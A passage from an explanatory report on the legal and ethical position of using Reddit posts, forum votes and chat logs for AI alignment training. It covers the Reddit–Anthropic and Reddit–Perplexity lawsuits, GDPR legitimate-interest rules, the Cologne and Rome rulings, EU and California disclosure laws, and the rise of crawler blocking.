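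Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on 12 August. Much of it covered the same issues as the federal hearing in March, so the earlier order evidently hadn't ended the dispute. Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, writes that Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about users' privacy but gave no sign of how he would rule. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

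If Reddit fully defeated the demurrer, its claims could go forward, but it would still have to prove the facts it has alleged.

### When a user deletes a post

Reddit's privacy argument depends largely on deletion. A company that has copied a post won't know if the user later deletes it, so Reddit offers licensees a deletion feed called the Compliance API. When a user deletes something, the feed prompts each licensee "to delete that content", according to the complaint as quoted in *Reddit sues Anthropic over AI scraping that retained users' deleted posts*. Reddit alleges that Anthropic never connected to the feed.

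Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, examined r/Advice, r/AmItheAsshole and r/relationship_advice, the three most popular subreddits on sensitive topics. Users had deleted roughly half of their submissions, most within the first day or week. The rate is probably lower on subreddits about less sensitive topics. Alignment training sets have included text from both r/AmItheAsshole and r/relationship_advice.

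A bot that copies new posts every hour will collect many that their writers are about to delete. One that arrives a month later will find most of those posts already gone, so it will omit them without having to track deletions. A licensee with a live feed also receives posts before they are deleted, and would hold more of them than the late scraper if it ignored deletion notifications.

Reddit's general point about outside copies is sound. Pushshift struggled to keep up with deletion requests, and people used it to look up messages that others had deleted, as the blog post *On TheoryOfReddit* recounts. Users who wanted their posts out of the archive had to opt out separately. Askell and colleagues, who relied on the archive, had no feed of later deletions.

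Google and OpenAI do receive the feed, but outsiders can't check whether they carry out the deletions, and the public accounts of the contracts come mostly from Reddit. A licensee can delete Ana's post from its stored data within minutes, but not from a model that has already trained on it. The feed also works only if Ana decides to delete the post. Her sister can't trigger it, even though the post is about her.

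If Reddit wanted only to protect deletions, it could offer its feed of deleted posts free to everyone who holds an old copy, including university researchers. A reasonable objection is that if the feed were widely available, anyone with a copy could use it to find exactly what people wanted to hide. Reddit could give the feed only to researchers who promised not to misuse it, but it couldn't easily supervise them.

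### Reddit posts copied from Google

In October 2025 Reddit brought a second case, in a federal court in New York, against the AI search company Perplexity and three businesses that sell scraping services: SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) accuses the scraping businesses of copying Reddit posts from Google's search results because they couldn't get them from Reddit directly.

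If Ana's post appeared in Google's results, the results page would show part of its text. Reddit alleges that the scrapers disguised their programs as ordinary people, hid their locations and collected almost three billion result pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025, or about 2,500 pages a second. Reddit says Perplexity was a customer of SerpApi, whose website listed Perplexity among its customers.

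Reddit also set a trap by putting out material that could have reached Perplexity by only one route. Reddit says the material turned up there, confirming that Perplexity was using Reddit data scraped from Google. This is better evidence than the bot logs in the Anthropic case because it traces text from its source to a product. Reddit adds that Perplexity cited Reddit forty times as often after receiving a letter telling it to stop. That figure counts citations in answers, and a company can look up and cite a post without training on it.

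For this reason, the case has less to do with alignment training sets than some headlines suggest. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* describes the data as meant for training Perplexity's models. Masnick describes Perplexity mainly as a search tool that links to its sources, and says its own models are modified versions of other companies' open models. The result could still affect training, because a developer could obtain posts for a dataset the same way.

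Reddit's main claim is under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technology that effectively controls access to copyrighted works. On 31 July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss most of the case. The judge found that Reddit had adequately alleged that copyright protects its own and its users' content and that Perplexity and SerpApi had evaded measures protecting that content, according to Mealey's *Judge: Perplexity, SerpApi Must Face Reddit's AI Scraping Claims* (2026). As in San Francisco, nobody has yet tested the allegations against evidence.

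The New York judge also dismissed Reddit's claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment, because federal copyright law preempted them. Thompson had let claims with the same names survive four months earlier. The two rulings don't necessarily conflict, because the accusations were different and Thompson had to resolve any doubt in favour of sending the case back. But other websites would be unwise to treat her order as a general rule that copyright law doesn't preempt such claims.

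In the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI, a court held that robots.txt does not effectively control access and compared it to a "keep off the grass" sign (Sookman, 2025). A forum that has only a robots.txt file will therefore find it hard to claim circumvention. Reddit says that both it and Google had more active defences.

### Whose permission should count?

Reddit's lawyers argue that whether a company may train on a book it has bought is a separate question from whether it may steal the book from a shop. The comparison is fair when applied to straining servers and breaking promises, which would be wrong whatever the law says about training. It works less well for the posts themselves, because Reddit gets them from its users for free, while a bookshop pays for its stock.

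Reddit's better argument is that users need somebody to bargain for them. Ana can't find out which companies hold her post, and Google wouldn't negotiate with her if she could. Reddit can put a deletion clause in a contract and cut off a customer that ignores it. It also has a commercial reason to protect users, since it needs them to keep posting. But a good bargaining agent would consult the people it represents, and none of the reported protections lets Ana leave her post on Reddit while keeping it out of the deals.

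Anthropic's best reply is that Congress has already decided who controls the copying of published writing. Copyright law gives that control to authors, limits it through fair use and lets it expire. If any website could forbid copying through its terms, it could block uses the law permits, even for text it doesn't own. A federal judge in California accepted much of this reasoning in 2024, when he dismissed a case by X, formerly Twitter, against the scraping company Bright Data. He objected that X was trying to set up a private copyright system over its users' posts.

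The contract may also be weaker than Reddit suggests. In another case against Bright Data, a court held that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not bar scraping public pages while logged out. Reddit's agreement may be worded more broadly, but Reddit still has to show that a bot's owner accepted it. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, thinks Reddit avoided copyright claims because they are harder to prove. He may be right, but the fact that Reddit doesn't own its users' posts would be reason enough. If Reddit can prove that Anthropic misled people about robots.txt, fair use would not excuse that.

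Masnick is more worried about the New York case because search engines, archives and many small tools also depend on automated copying of public pages. He accepts that scraping can burden websites, but he argues that Reddit's theory would let a company control access to text it doesn't own, on a site it doesn't run. The scrapers took the posts from Google, which isn't suing in this case. Perplexity likewise says it is defending people's right to free and fair access. A strict rule might also leave preference data from forums to the richest developers, since Google can afford $60 million a year for a licence but the Stanford team that built SHP could not have paid anything like that.

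This objection is strongest for reading, searching and preserving posts, but it doesn't follow that a company should be free to train a commercial model on anything people can read. In Nissenbaum's terms, the recipient and the conditions have changed even though the text is still public. A court or legislature could protect archives and search engines while setting separate rules for training. Neither Reddit's contract nor a general right to scrape would separate these uses very precisely.

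The users share Reddit's interest in deletion and Anthropic's view that Reddit does not own their posts. Users in the 2020 survey by Gilbert and colleagues rated a use as more appropriate when researchers asked them first, which neither company offers to do. If Reddit wins, it can sell Ana's post to more customers on better terms, while other developers may be able to take the post for free if Anthropic wins.

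Ana could in theory sue, since she owns the copyright. She would first have to register her post with the US Copyright Office, then pay for lawyers and face a fair use defence, though her few paragraphs have almost no market value. Writers could sue together to share the cost, but that has also been difficult. In *Cousart v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over scraped data, the judge dismissed the case because of flaws in how the plaintiffs had set out their claims. Ana's sister, who wrote nothing, would have no copyright claim.

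### Evidence that only a trial might bring out

Lawyers need some basis for what they put in a complaint, but they can include things they have only inferred. At the start of its New York complaint, Reddit makes the standard statement that it speaks from knowledge about its own actions and "upon information and belief" about everything else. The same distinction is useful for reading the California case, where Reddit knows what its servers recorded and what it offered Anthropic but can only infer what Anthropic stored, filtered and trained on.

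The missing records are inside Anthropic and would include its crawler's history, lists of the sources in each training set, and any instructions to staff about deleted posts. If the case goes forward, Reddit can demand such documents and question employees under oath. This evidence could show for the first time whether a leading company's preference data still contains forum votes, or whether Anthropic dropped them after its 2021 experiments.

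The public might still learn very little, because courts often let companies keep commercially sensitive documents sealed and the two sides may settle before a trial. Lee has said that Reddit would prefer an agreement outside court, according to Claims Journal (2025). Anthropic might then become another licensee and start receiving the deletion feed, but the people whose posts it had already used would probably never find out which posts those were.

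## What data protection and disclosure rules require

Ana's sister has no claim under copyright or a forum's user agreement, but Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does cover her. Ana's post is personal data about both women if a reader could identify them, even though it was already public.

Under the GDPR, an organisation that uses personal data needs one of six lawful bases, which include consent and a contract with the person. AI developers mostly rely on another, "legitimate interests", which doesn't require them to ask anyone's permission. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) points out that the law does not rank these bases. A developer who never asked users for consent therefore hasn't broken the law for that reason alone. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, wrote the opinion because Ireland's regulator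 had asked how the GDPR applies to AI models.

### The legitimate interests test

A developer can rely on legitimate interests only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. Purpose: the interest is lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative.
2. Necessity: the personal data serves that purpose, and no less intrusive way of achieving it exists.
3. Balance: the interests and rights of the people in the data do not outweigh the developer's.

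The developer carries out this assessment itself, before using the data, and should keep a record that a regulator can inspect. People then have a right to object, but they must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the developer can refuse if it shows compelling grounds.

### Forum posts turned into preference pairs

A developer who wants to train a reward model on votes from family-advice forums should pass the first step of the legitimate interest test easily, because the EDPB gives building a conversational assistant as an example of a legitimate interest. Saying only that the posts might be useful someday would be too vague.

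Necessity is harder to show. If the developer could reach its goal without personal data, the use of personal data isn't necessary, and regulators should look closely at the amount involved. The WorldPM experiments weaken the developer's case, because a reward model trained only on votes from a mathematics site did better on a general test than one trained on Reddit. The developer could answer that the test is a poor measure of how well a model advises a frightened relative, which is presumably the skill it wanted those forums to teach.

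It could also pay people to compare responses. Whether that option defeats the claim of necessity depends on how well an alternative has to work. The opinion refers to alternatives that work "just as effectively", but a footnote quotes an adviser to the EU's highest court who thought an alternative need only perform adequately. Paid comparisons would meet the adviser's standard more easily.

At the third step, Ana's public posting helps the developer's case, but three facts weaken it: she has no relationship with the developer, she may have posted before chatbots existed, and scraping gathers personal data indiscriminately from very many people. The EDPB asks what people could reasonably expect when they shared the information, and whether they even know it is online, which the sister may not.

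Safeguards can tip the balance in a developer's favor if the law doesn't already require them. A developer might mask names, skip forums on intrusive subjects, obey robots.txt, keep a list of people who don't want their posts collected, or wait between collecting the posts and training on them so that people can object. The case under this test would be fairly good for a developer who used votes on engineering questions and removed the usernames, but poor for one who copied r/AskDocs.

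The sister's medication raises a further problem because it is health data, which Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the person having plainly made the information public. Ana could meet the second exception for her own illness by posting about it, but it's hard to see how she could meet it for her sister.

### A company's own chat logs

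A chatbot maker that wants to train on its users' conversations has the same purpose, and can argue necessity more easily because real requests are hard to invent. But it could train only on the chats of people who opt in, as Anthropic did until September 2025, so it would have to explain why that less intrusive source isn't enough. One reason might be that people who volunteer differ from other users. The EDPB notes that the less intrusive options may depend on whether the company deals with people directly. A chatbot maker does, so it can ask users on screen whether they agree to the training.

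The balance also differs from the forum case. Chats are private, and people confide in them, but the company can tell its users about training and let them refuse. The EDPB counts an unconditional opt-out, offered before training starts, as a safeguard beyond the ordinary right to object, so the opt-out switches that several companies provide matter legally.

They carry less weight if users don't know about them. According to the opinion, a mention in a privacy policy doesn't by itself mean that users can reasonably expect the training, and most regular users in the 2024 British survey did not know that such training could happen. The opinion also cites a 2023 judgment about Meta, in which the EU's highest court doubted that "product improvement" could override users' interests, given the scale of the processing and that users could not reasonably expect it. The court was especially doubtful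 where the user was a child, which matters for chatbots that allow teenagers.

Neither case gives the sister much control. She can object in principle, but the opt-out switch belongs to Ana's account.

### When a model counts as personal data

If a trained model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it. A model stores parameters and not sentences, but it can still absorb personal data that somebody later extracts, so the EDPB doesn't treat every model as anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it, or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must take account of all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

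These conditions apply to every person in the data, so a low average rate of leakage would not be enough. The opinion gives no figure for what counts as insignificant. The success rates in Furukawa and Oprea's experiments would be hard to call insignificant, though their set-up made recovery easier than usual. Regulators may expect less testing of a model that only a company's own staff can use than of one that anybody can download. Passing tests against known attacks shows only that a model resists those attacks.

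If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine it, restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, the regulator can order the deletion of the whole dataset or of the model itself, provided this is proportionate. It may consider whether retraining would repair the damage. What happens to later uses of the model depends on what the model retains and who is running it:

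| After unlawful training | Effect on later use, according to the EDPB |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data and the same company runs it | The original breach counts against the company when a regulator assesses the later use |
| The model retains personal data and another company runs it | The second company should have checked where the data came from, and can't ignore a breach that a regulator or court has found |
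| The model is truly anonymous | The breach does not affect the running of the model, but a regulator can still act over the training |

The last row favors developers, because a company could train unlawfully on forum posts, produce a model that never reveals them, and keep the benefit unless a regulator took action over the training itself.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

In May 2025 a consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users. The court refused on 23 May. It held that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025), which finds the ruling convincing.

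The judges went through the same three steps. They accepted Meta's purpose. On necessity, they accepted that training needs large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise, as heise's *Urgent decision* reports. They also accepted that synthetic data would not have been as suitable. In the balancing step, they gave weight to the fact that Meta removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, that users could object before training began, and that anyone could already read the posts, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

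A German court found that Meta's users could expect their posts to be used for AI training from June 2024, when Meta announced it. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the court could not establish this expectation for earlier posts, but it still decided the overall balance of interests in Meta's favour. The earlier posts were the weakest part of Meta's case, which matters for alignment training sets because many of the forum posts in them are from long before June 2024.

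Hamburg's data protection authority had argued against parts of this at the hearing. Another Taylor Wessing (2025) article reports the authority's view that a post isn't public if people must log in to see it, and that users couldn't have foreseen AI training when they wrote the older posts. The authority also objected to Meta taking full credit for removing details such as card numbers, which Meta never needed. It accepted that the law could allow Meta to use posts written after mid-2024.

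The court was also lenient about sensitive information. The judges reasoned that users who reveal something about themselves in a public post must realise that anyone can find it. For information about third parties, they thought the prohibition takes effect only when the person asks for its removal from the post or the training data. heise's *Cologne ruling* adds that the judges were not entirely sure of this. On their reading, Ana's sister would have to find the post and ask for removal before the special protection for her health data applied.

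The court was ruling on an urgent request for an injunction, and German procedure doesn't allow such rulings to be appealed to the federal court. A full trial could still reach a different result. The ruling is most useful to companies that, like Meta, host the posts and can notify the people who wrote them. The Stanford team behind SHP, for instance, had no such relationship with Reddit's users.

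### Italy's fine against OpenAI

Italy's regulator, the Garante, reached the opposite conclusion about ChatGPT. It found that OpenAI had trained on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, and announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. It also objected to OpenAI's privacy notice, lack of age checks and failure to report a data breach.

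The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the judge considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante had no authority to impose the penalty. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published the day after the annulment, incorrectly describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision.

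Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Garante adopted its decision. The court held that the Garante should have handed over the file, even though the Garante had begun the case lawfully. The best-known European finding against training on personal data therefore has no legal force. The accusation about training remains undecided, and ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take it up. In urgent proceedings, the Cologne court has approved one company's use of public posts.

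### The EU's proposed changes

In late 2025 the European Commission proposed a new GDPR article, 88c, that would recognise AI training as a legitimate interest. It is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. The EU's data protection bodies supported the idea in February 2026 on condition that it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026), but by April the member states were drafting a text that rejected it. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the clause was still missing in June.

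It came back in the autumn. On 21 October the member states agreed a negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), that includes the clause under the name Article 88bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) summarises the main points:

- Companies may use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, with safeguards and a right to object.
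- Sensitive data may be in training sets only incidentally. A company that finds any must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.
- Data with names replaced by codes would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it.

A company that downloads the WildChat chat logs probably couldn't trace the hashed IP addresses in them. But the masking missed some identifying details in the conversations themselves, so anyone who has the text could still identify some people.

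None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October.

The campaign group noyb, founded by the privacy lawyer Max Schrems, calls the plan a "digital expropriation". noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that almost any use of personal data, including chats people typed decades ago, would become lawful if it happened in the context of AI, and that the safeguards only repeat existing duties. KIberblick reads the text more narrowly and points out that the legitimate interests basis still requires the balancing step. That reading is more convincing on the wording KIberblick describes, but noyb has a point about the likely effect, since a regulator would find it harder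 to rule against AI training after legislators had named it as an acceptable use.

noyb says Germany supported the change, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole. Germany's reported objections concerned trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, so it may well have backed the part on AI.

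### California's privacy act

The United States has no general federal privacy law. California, where many AI companies are based, protects its residents through the California Consumer Privacy Act. Unlike the GDPR, the act excludes from its definition of personal information anything a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public. It therefore mostly doesn't cover what Ana posts openly about herself.

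Her sister's position is less clear. The act also excludes information that a person confided to someone who then passed it on, unless that person had restricted it to a specific audience. If the sister had told Ana to keep the story to herself, the act might still protect it.

Chats are not public, so the act does cover them when a company can link them to someone, but it doesn't require the company to ask before training. The company must tell users what it collects and why, and keep its use of the data reasonably necessary and proportionate to those purposes or compatible ones. Users can have data deleted and can stop the company from selling it, but they have no general right to opt out of the company's own training. The right to deletion covers what a business collected from the person making the request, so if Ana typed the story, her sister can't use this right to remove it.

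An amendment to the California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2025, specifies that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it, which is similar to the EDPB's view of models. But the act applies to for-profit businesses above a certain size, so it generally doesn't cover universities or non-profits such as Ai2, which have released several of the main public datasets.

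### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has required companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about face recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built on data that its app for children had collected without their parents' permission.

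Both cases were settlements, and neither concerned a language model, but they show that deletion is a practical penalty, at least for a small model with one obvious data source. Deleting a chatbot whose reward model had learned from a hundred datasets would cost far more, and a regulator might accept retraining instead.

The FTC's approach suits cases where a company broke a promise to the person whose data it used. In 2024 the agency warned that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly changed its terms to permit AI training on data it already held. A chatbot maker that trained on conversations after promising not to would be an obvious target. The FTC would need a different argument against a third party who scraped ShareGPT, because that person had made no promise to ShareGPT's users.

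### What developers must disclose about training data

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027. The Commission's template for the summary covers every stage of training, explicitly including alignment, but it asks for much less detail than someone tracing a forum post would need:

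| Source | What the template asks for |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | names of the large ones, meaning those above 3% of all the public data of that type, and a general description of the rest |
| Scraped websites | the top 10% of domains by amount of content, or for smaller companies the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer |
| Users' data | whether the developer trained on it, and a general description of the products it came from |

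Most alignment training sets fall below the 3% threshold, so developers don't have to name them. Suppose a developer trains on public datasets containing 5 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. The developer must name only the datasets that exceed 150 billion tokens. A million WildChat conversations of 2,000 tokens each would total 2 billion, so the developer could leave WildChat unnamed even if it supplied most of the prompts for the alignment stage. Size is a poor measure of a dataset's importance at this stage, because developers use small datasets to change a model's behaviour a great deal.

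California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, has no such threshold. It requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post documentation on their training data, and its definition of training includes fine-tuning. Developers must give the sources or owners of the datasets and state whether the data includes personal information, whether they bought or licensed it, and when they collected it. But the law requires only a "high-level summary", so a developer may be able to describe categories instead of naming datasets.

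Such descriptions can be very general. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, published in May 2025 before either duty applied, lists public web text, non-public data from third parties, work by labelling services and paid contractors, chats from users who had opted in, and data generated at Anthropic. This list shows that users' chats played some part, but not which stage of training used them or whether any preference pairs came from Reddit.

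By contrast, Ai2 released the data for Olmo 3, so WildChat users can find out that Ai2 used the collection and can search the data for their own words. Neither law would have required Ai2 to publish that much.

### Opt-out or prior consent

Supporters of a flexible basis argue that requiring consent would rule out a lot of harmless and useful training, because nobody can contact most of the people who answered engineering questions in 2012. The law firm Osborne Clarke welcomes the EU proposals because they would add legal certainty where developers have found the current rules hard to apply. A balancing test can also protect people whom consent leaves out, such as Ana's sister, because a developer relying on legitimate interests has to weigh their interests.

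That protection depends on how well the developer does the weighing, which outsiders rarely see. The developer benefits from a favourable result, and the regulators who might correct it have so far issued one large fine over ChatGPT, which a court annulled. People also can't opt out of a preference dataset unless they know it contains their posts, and they can seldom learn this from the disclosures the rules require.

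noyb wants companies to ask first. Some professionals who apply these rules agree. In a survey of 114 senior compliance staff in Irish financial services, 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent, according to Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*. The group is small and has a professional interest in strict rules, but it also knows how companies handle data. The Swiss donation experiment suggests that asking needn't leave a developer with nothing, though a company should expect fewer people to agree.

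The case for prior consent is strongest for a company's own chat logs. The company has the user's attention, can explain the use in a sentence, and can record the answer. It would lose some data and variety, but it couldn't claim that asking was impractical. For old forum posts, a consent rule would in practice ban their use. That seems excessive for an answer about bicycle gears but much more reasonable for a story about someone's medication. A law could require consent for intimate subjects and allow an opt-out for the rest. Developers would then have to sort posts by subject, which OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing when they chose their subreddits.

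## How access has narrowed and what is replacing the old sources

A developer who wants new forum posts will usually face the forum's own restrictions long before any action by a regulator. Since 2023, many websites have disallowed AI crawlers, Reddit has begun to require approval for access to its posts, and Stack Exchange has attached a condition to its data dump. Developers have turned to other sources of prompts and judgements, some of which fit the writers' wishes better than the forums did.

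### What 14,000 websites told crawlers

The fullest record of the change up to 2024 covers general training data, not alignment training sets. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues tracked about 14,000 websites that had supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. These public collections are based on Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive.

The team took the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to each collection, about 3,950 in all, and added 10,000 chosen at random from the sites found in all three. They used the Internet Archive's monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt barred at least one of the AI organisations they tracked from the whole site.

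By that measure, restricted text rose from about 1% of the three collections in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Sites' terms of service were stricter and limited the use of 45% to 55% of the text in some way. News sites, forums and social media accounted for most of the restrictions.

These percentages describe text that developers already had. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, so a forum that barred crawlers in 2024 is still in it, and only later crawls will miss the forum's posts. The measure also counts a site as restricted even if it barred only one company. Among C4's largest sources, sites that barred OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the text, compared with 13.3% for sites that barred Anthropic and 4.1% for sites that barred Meta.

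Sites' terms and robots.txt files often conflicted. In the same group, 35.1% of the text came from sites whose terms prohibited crawling but whose robots.txt didn't restrict it. (The paper describes these sites as having no robots.txt file, but its own timeline shows that nearly all of C4's largest sources had one by then.) Another 20.3% came from sites whose terms didn't prohibit crawling but whose robots.txt blocked some crawlers. Some owners also blocked the wrong names. About 4.5% of sites barred "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic says it doesn't use, but not its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

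### Blocking in 2025 and 2026

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that by September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited websites barred OpenAI's training crawler, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. These figures count sites rather than amounts of text, so they don't continue the 2024 series, but robots.txt files archived since 2023 show the same upward trend.

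Ordinary websites opt out of AI training much less often. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million sites in five countries in October 2026 and found that the share opting out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These figures are probably too low, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, which seldom records sites that block its crawler. A random sample of Slovak sites suggested that such lists miss about a third of the opt-outs there.

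Lawenda also asked who had set each opt-out. In the Czech Republic, 78% of opt-outs came from the default setting of one online shop platform, Shoptet, which apparently introduced it in August or September 2026. Without that setting, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84%. Shopkeepers can change the default, but an opt-out doesn't show that they considered whether to allow crawlers. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent", and the term fits forums even better. If the family-advice forum bars crawlers, its owners have decided for Ana, who may have wanted to allow them and can't set a robots.txt rule for her own post.

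Robots.txt files also show less about crawler access than they used to. PPC Land reports that enforcement is moving to the network, where companies such as Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, can refuse a crawler's requests. These blocks don't appear in a site's robots.txt file. Meanwhile, Cloudflare says in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that AI training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the subject because it offers tools for controlling crawlers.

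### How Reddit and Stack Exchange closed their archives

In April 2023 Reddit announced charges for heavy use of its API, the interface through which programs fetch posts. Fortune (2023) reported that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said researchers would keep free access. Soon afterwards Reddit cut off Pushshift, the archive that supplied Anthropic's Reddit pairs. *Restricting Reddit Data Access Threatens Online Safety & Public-Interest Research*, an open letter to Huffman from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, said that thousands of academics relied on Pushshift.

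The promised access was slow to arrive. According to Fast Company Middle East, a laboratory at Cornell waited months for an answer and got one only through a personal contact at Reddit. Reddit then set up a programme for researchers. *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!*, an update from OpenMined, Reddit's partner in the project, reported that the programme had reached "dozens" of them. Yet *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data* (Snurb, 2025) records a speaker at a conference in October 2025 still complaining that it had failed to materialise. *WikiReddit* (2025) describes a public dataset built through the programme, so it did exist, but evidently many researchers had seen no sign of it.

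In November 2025 Reddit stopped letting programmers register for the API on their own. Under its *Responsible Builder Policy*, everyone now needs explicit approval to use the API and to train an AI model on Reddit data, even for non-commercial purposes. Researchers must not keep copies longer than their project requires, and must rerun their queries on the latest export so that deleted posts drop out of their results. These last two rules would have protected people far better than the practices behind the older datasets did.

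Stack Exchange restricted access to its archive less tightly. For years it uploaded its data dump to the Internet Archive, where anyone could download it. In 2024 it moved the files to its own site, where users must log in and confirm that their project doesn't include training a large language model. The answers keep their Creative Commons licence, so people who obtain the files can still upload them elsewhere, and some do.

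| Dataset | Where the text came from | What a team would face today |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Reddit pairs | Pushshift | Pushshift is closed to researchers |
| Stanford's SHP | Reddit itself | Reddit must approve both the training and the release |
| Anthropic's Stack Exchange pairs | the public data dump | a login and a promise not to train a language model |
| ShareGPT collections | the site's list of shared chats | the list has gone |
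| WildChat | the makers' own free chatbot | only the cost of running the models |

Nobody could rebuild the first two from Reddit today without the company's agreement, and nobody could rebuild the ShareGPT collections from their original source at all. Even with Reddit's agreement, a new SHP would lack most of what users have deleted, which is better for those users. On the advice subreddits that Reagle examined, users had deleted about half of the submissions.

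The restrictions mostly affect researchers who obey them, because teams that aren't concerned about permission can get data more easily from existing archives. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) used old Pushshift files covering 2006 to 2022, and *Reddit Rehab* (2025) used comments up to November 2023 from Arctic Shift, an unofficial archive.

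### Was consent the reason?

Reddit had several motives for restricting access, and the commercial ones are better documented. It complained that AI companies took its data for free, and within a year it was selling them licences. An app developer who had spoken to Reddit's staff told users in 2023 that the company also cited server costs and revenue lost when people avoided the official app. Pushshift's slow handling of deletion requests was one reason given for cutting it off. That concern was genuine enough to reappear in Reddit's licences and rules for researchers, but it doesn't explain why Reddit charged for access.

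*Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider pattern in which language models made users' posts valuable and platforms became more cautious about giving them away. X ended free access in 2023 and charged from $100 a month for 10,000 posts to $5,000 a month for a million. Facebook's 2018 restrictions were more clearly about consent, because they followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users who had not agreed to it.

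EU copyright law has had some influence, because it lets companies mine text unless the rights holder objects in a machine-readable form. This gives website owners a reason to publish an opt-out. But opt-out rates differ more than fivefold among the five countries in Lawenda's study, which all share those rules. The platforms that sites use account for 84% to 90% of the gap between Germany and the Czech Republic or Slovakia.

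Some of the move away from forum posts would have happened even if every archive had stayed open. Lambert explains that preference training works best when the responses being compared come from the model in training or a close relative of it, which rules out votes on Reddit comments from 2015. Banerjee and colleagues likewise found that training on SHP eventually made chatbots worse.

### What developers use instead

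Five sources have largely replaced forum posts and scraped chats, and they differ in nearly every way that matters to the people who write the text.

| Source | Cost | Consent | Whose requests it reflects | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own chat logs | very little per prompt, once the product has users | usually an opt-out | the product's users | that company |
| Licensed posts | tens of millions of dollars a year for Reddit | the forum agrees on its members' behalf | people who post on forums | the richest developers |
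| Synthetic prompts | often under a cent | none from the people behind the seed examples | whatever the seeds and the model favour | almost anyone |
| Paid experts | from about a dollar to well over $10 a comparison | agreement to a known job | people following instructions | well-funded teams |
| Donated conversations | small payments or nothing | explicit | people willing to donate | depends on what the donors agreed to |

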